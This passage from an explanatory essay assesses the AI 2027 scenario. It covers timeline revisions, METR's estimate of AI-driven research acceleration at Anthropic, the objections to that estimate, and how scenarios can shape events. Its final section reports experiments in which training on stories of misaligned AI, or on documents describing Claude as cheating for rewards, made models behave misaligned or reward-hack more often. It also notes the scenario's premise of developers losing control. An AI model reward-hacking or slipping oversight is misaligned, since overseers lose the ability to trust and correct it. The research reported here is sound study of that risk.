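A forecast like this depends mainly on how fast the doubling times shorten, which Lifland had partly guessed, and hardly at all on what AI can do today. The team conceded that a graph it had shared did not show a typical result of the model, and it dropped one of its arguments for expecting doubling times to shorten. The error also affects the grading, because task lengths in February 2026 were at 104 percent of the pace predicted by the corrected curve but only 66 percent of the pace shown in the original graph.

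The criticism also helped change Lifland's forecast. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The team forecasts several milestones that people often mix up. An *Automated Coder* is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is an AI so good that a company would rather give up its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. The team uses AGI to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which is stricter than most definitions.

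| Milestone | Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. He had pushed it back by about two and a half years, but some of the articles made the change look bigger by comparing his old most likely year with a new median. Some also implied that he had once been confident about 2027.

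Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their median dates for AGI about a year and a half earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, they explain that the task lengths METR measured were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

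A forecaster who revises their forecast in both directions is probably responding to evidence, but these revisions are large compared with the time left. A government that planned around Lifland's January median for an Automated Coder would have lost two of its six years of preparation by August.

### METR's estimate and the November update

The largest change came in November 2026. METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees, reviewed internal data, and reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

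According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

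The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

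Outsiders cannot check the whole argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and took no payment. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out what the estimate would mean for their forecasts. They inferred that AI is now making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is

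2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

With METR's lower figure of 1.3, the same calculation gives 1.2, and with its higher figure of 3 it gives 2.4.

In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up progress by this much until about five months later. So on the measure that critics had called the most important, the scenario looked far too fast in February and too slow in November. Both verdicts depend on estimates, because nobody observes uplift directly.

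The result surprised the team's own model. In August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. One explanation is that the model was wrong. Another is that METR's estimate is too high. Suppose someone trusted the model's 4 percent and thought that a study like METR's would report such a large speedup by mistake one time in ten. After reading the report, they should put the chance that the speedup is real at

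0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10) ≈ 0.29

The team had other reasons to doubt its model but gave METR's finding much more weight. All its members now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AGI before 2028, by their demanding definition, at between 35 and 65 percent. Mowshowitz thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

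### Whether this means superintelligence soon

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later argued that people were reading too much into them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. METR's report therefore contains no evidence about the AI Futures Project's assumption that once AI can do that research, it will soon learn to do nearly everything else. People who expect superintelligence to take longer usually dispute this assumption. They think progress will then depend on things such as collecting data in other fields, which faster AI research may not provide.

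This is a good objection to treating the report as a forecast of superintelligence. It is less reassuring about safety, because in *AI 2027* the developers begin to lose control before superintelligence arrives, while AI is taking over AI research.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speedup. The dispute turns on how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this in three steps:

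1. Models improve because of better algorithms and more training compute (computing power used for training). If growth in training compute hasn't sped up, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they have to work at the square of that rate, or four to nine times as fast.
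3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing. It might now be about ten times.

Anthropic employees reported a speedup of about 12 times in informal polls, which fits. But Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models, and doubts that the researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their team's staff or 30 percent of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

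The OpenAI figure is probably too low for this purpose, because the researchers compared the latest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. It still suggests that the answer depends heavily on how someone asks the question.

More computing power for experiments could explain part of the acceleration instead. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but Tadepalli says it did not rule out experimental compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

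(labor)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

Doubling experimental compute relative to its usual trend would then make software progress 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast, even if researchers worked no faster. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more computing power, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. Tadepalli infers this from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. Data on how Anthropic divides its computing power would help settle the question, but the company has good commercial reasons to keep them secret.

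### What a good grade can show

A scenario that has matched events so far deserves more trust than one that has not. How much more depends on what its critics expected, because predictions that both sides would have made can't show which side is right. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* said that even a hardcore skeptic would probably not have expected the scenario to be much further off by mid-2025, only a few months after it was published. Another said that their own expectations about the technology began to differ from the scenario's only at the start of 2027.

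A long list of correct predictions may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a supporter of the scenario thought each of ten predictions was 80 percent likely and a skeptic thought each was 60 percent likely. If the predictions were independent and all came true, the evidence would favor the supporter by (0.8/0.6)¹⁰, or about 18 to 1. But if all ten depended on one trend, such as growth in computing power, they would succeed or fail together, and the ratio would be only 1.3 to 1. Most of the numbers in *AI 2027* depend on a few such trends. Nor can anyone rerun 2025 to find out whether the scenario was accurate or lucky.

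People can agree about the trends and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think the scores are weak evidence of how close AI is to doing people's jobs. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the startup Mechanize. Accurate predictions of benchmark scores would not settle their disagreement.

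Kokotajlo thinks his record deserves some weight, but not too much. *AI 2027* covers fewer years than his 2021 essay, which made it easier to get right. But it also includes more changes in the technology, such as new kinds of model and an intelligence explosion, which he expects to make it harder.

The grades are least informative about whether the story ends well. Both endings of *AI 2027* share every event up to the committee's decision in October 2027, so even a perfect record until then would not be evidence for one over the other. Which ending is closer to the truth depends on whether developers can align their systems and what people do if they can't, and the benchmark and revenue figures don't measure either of these.

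### How publishing a scenario can change events

A scenario about AI can affect the people it describes. Vice President J. D. Vance, whom the *AI 2027* team had picked to win the 2028 election, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. His remark doesn't show that the scenario changed any policy, and readers in government could draw opposite lessons from it. One might conclude that the United States needs a treaty with China, and another that it needs to win the AI race.

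Investors may have reacted to a scenario too. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a story set in June 2028, in which AI replaces so many office workers that consumer spending collapses and unemployment passes 10 percent. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction. Share prices fell on the next trading day, including those of DoorDash and American Express, which the story had named. Many news reports attributed the fall to the story.

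The story was probably one of several causes of the fall in share prices. President Trump had announced new tariffs that weekend, and Anthropic published a claim the same day that its AI could modernize old business software, which hurt IBM's shares. A fairer test would compare the share prices of companies in the story with those of similar companies that it left out. Even a clear effect on prices would show only that investors took the idea seriously, because a share price can fall over a story that never comes true.

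A warning can also prevent what it describes. Before the year 2000, engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail when the date changed. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, while others credited the repairs. Countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. That suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries used software that others had already repaired.

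AI forecasts will be at least as hard to judge. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but the post presenting them also calls for companies to pause. If companies pause and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Graders would have to look at the team's predictions for the months before the pause.

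Scenarios might influence AI systems, because developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes many stories about AI turning against people. In early 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about AI behaving well cut the rate from 45 to 9 percent. Further training of the kind developers use to make chatbots helpful weakened these effects but did not remove them.

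In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that described Claude as a system that cheats to get higher rewards, and the models then cheated more. Ordinary further training removed the worst of this behavior.

Neither experiment shows that *AI 2027* has made any model more dangerous. One scenario is a tiny part of the text developers train models on, and the researchers added far more than one document. The models were also much smaller or less thoroughly trained than the systems people worry about. If the effect carries over to those systems, developers could counter it by adding more examples of AI behaving well, without anyone having to stop publishing warnings.
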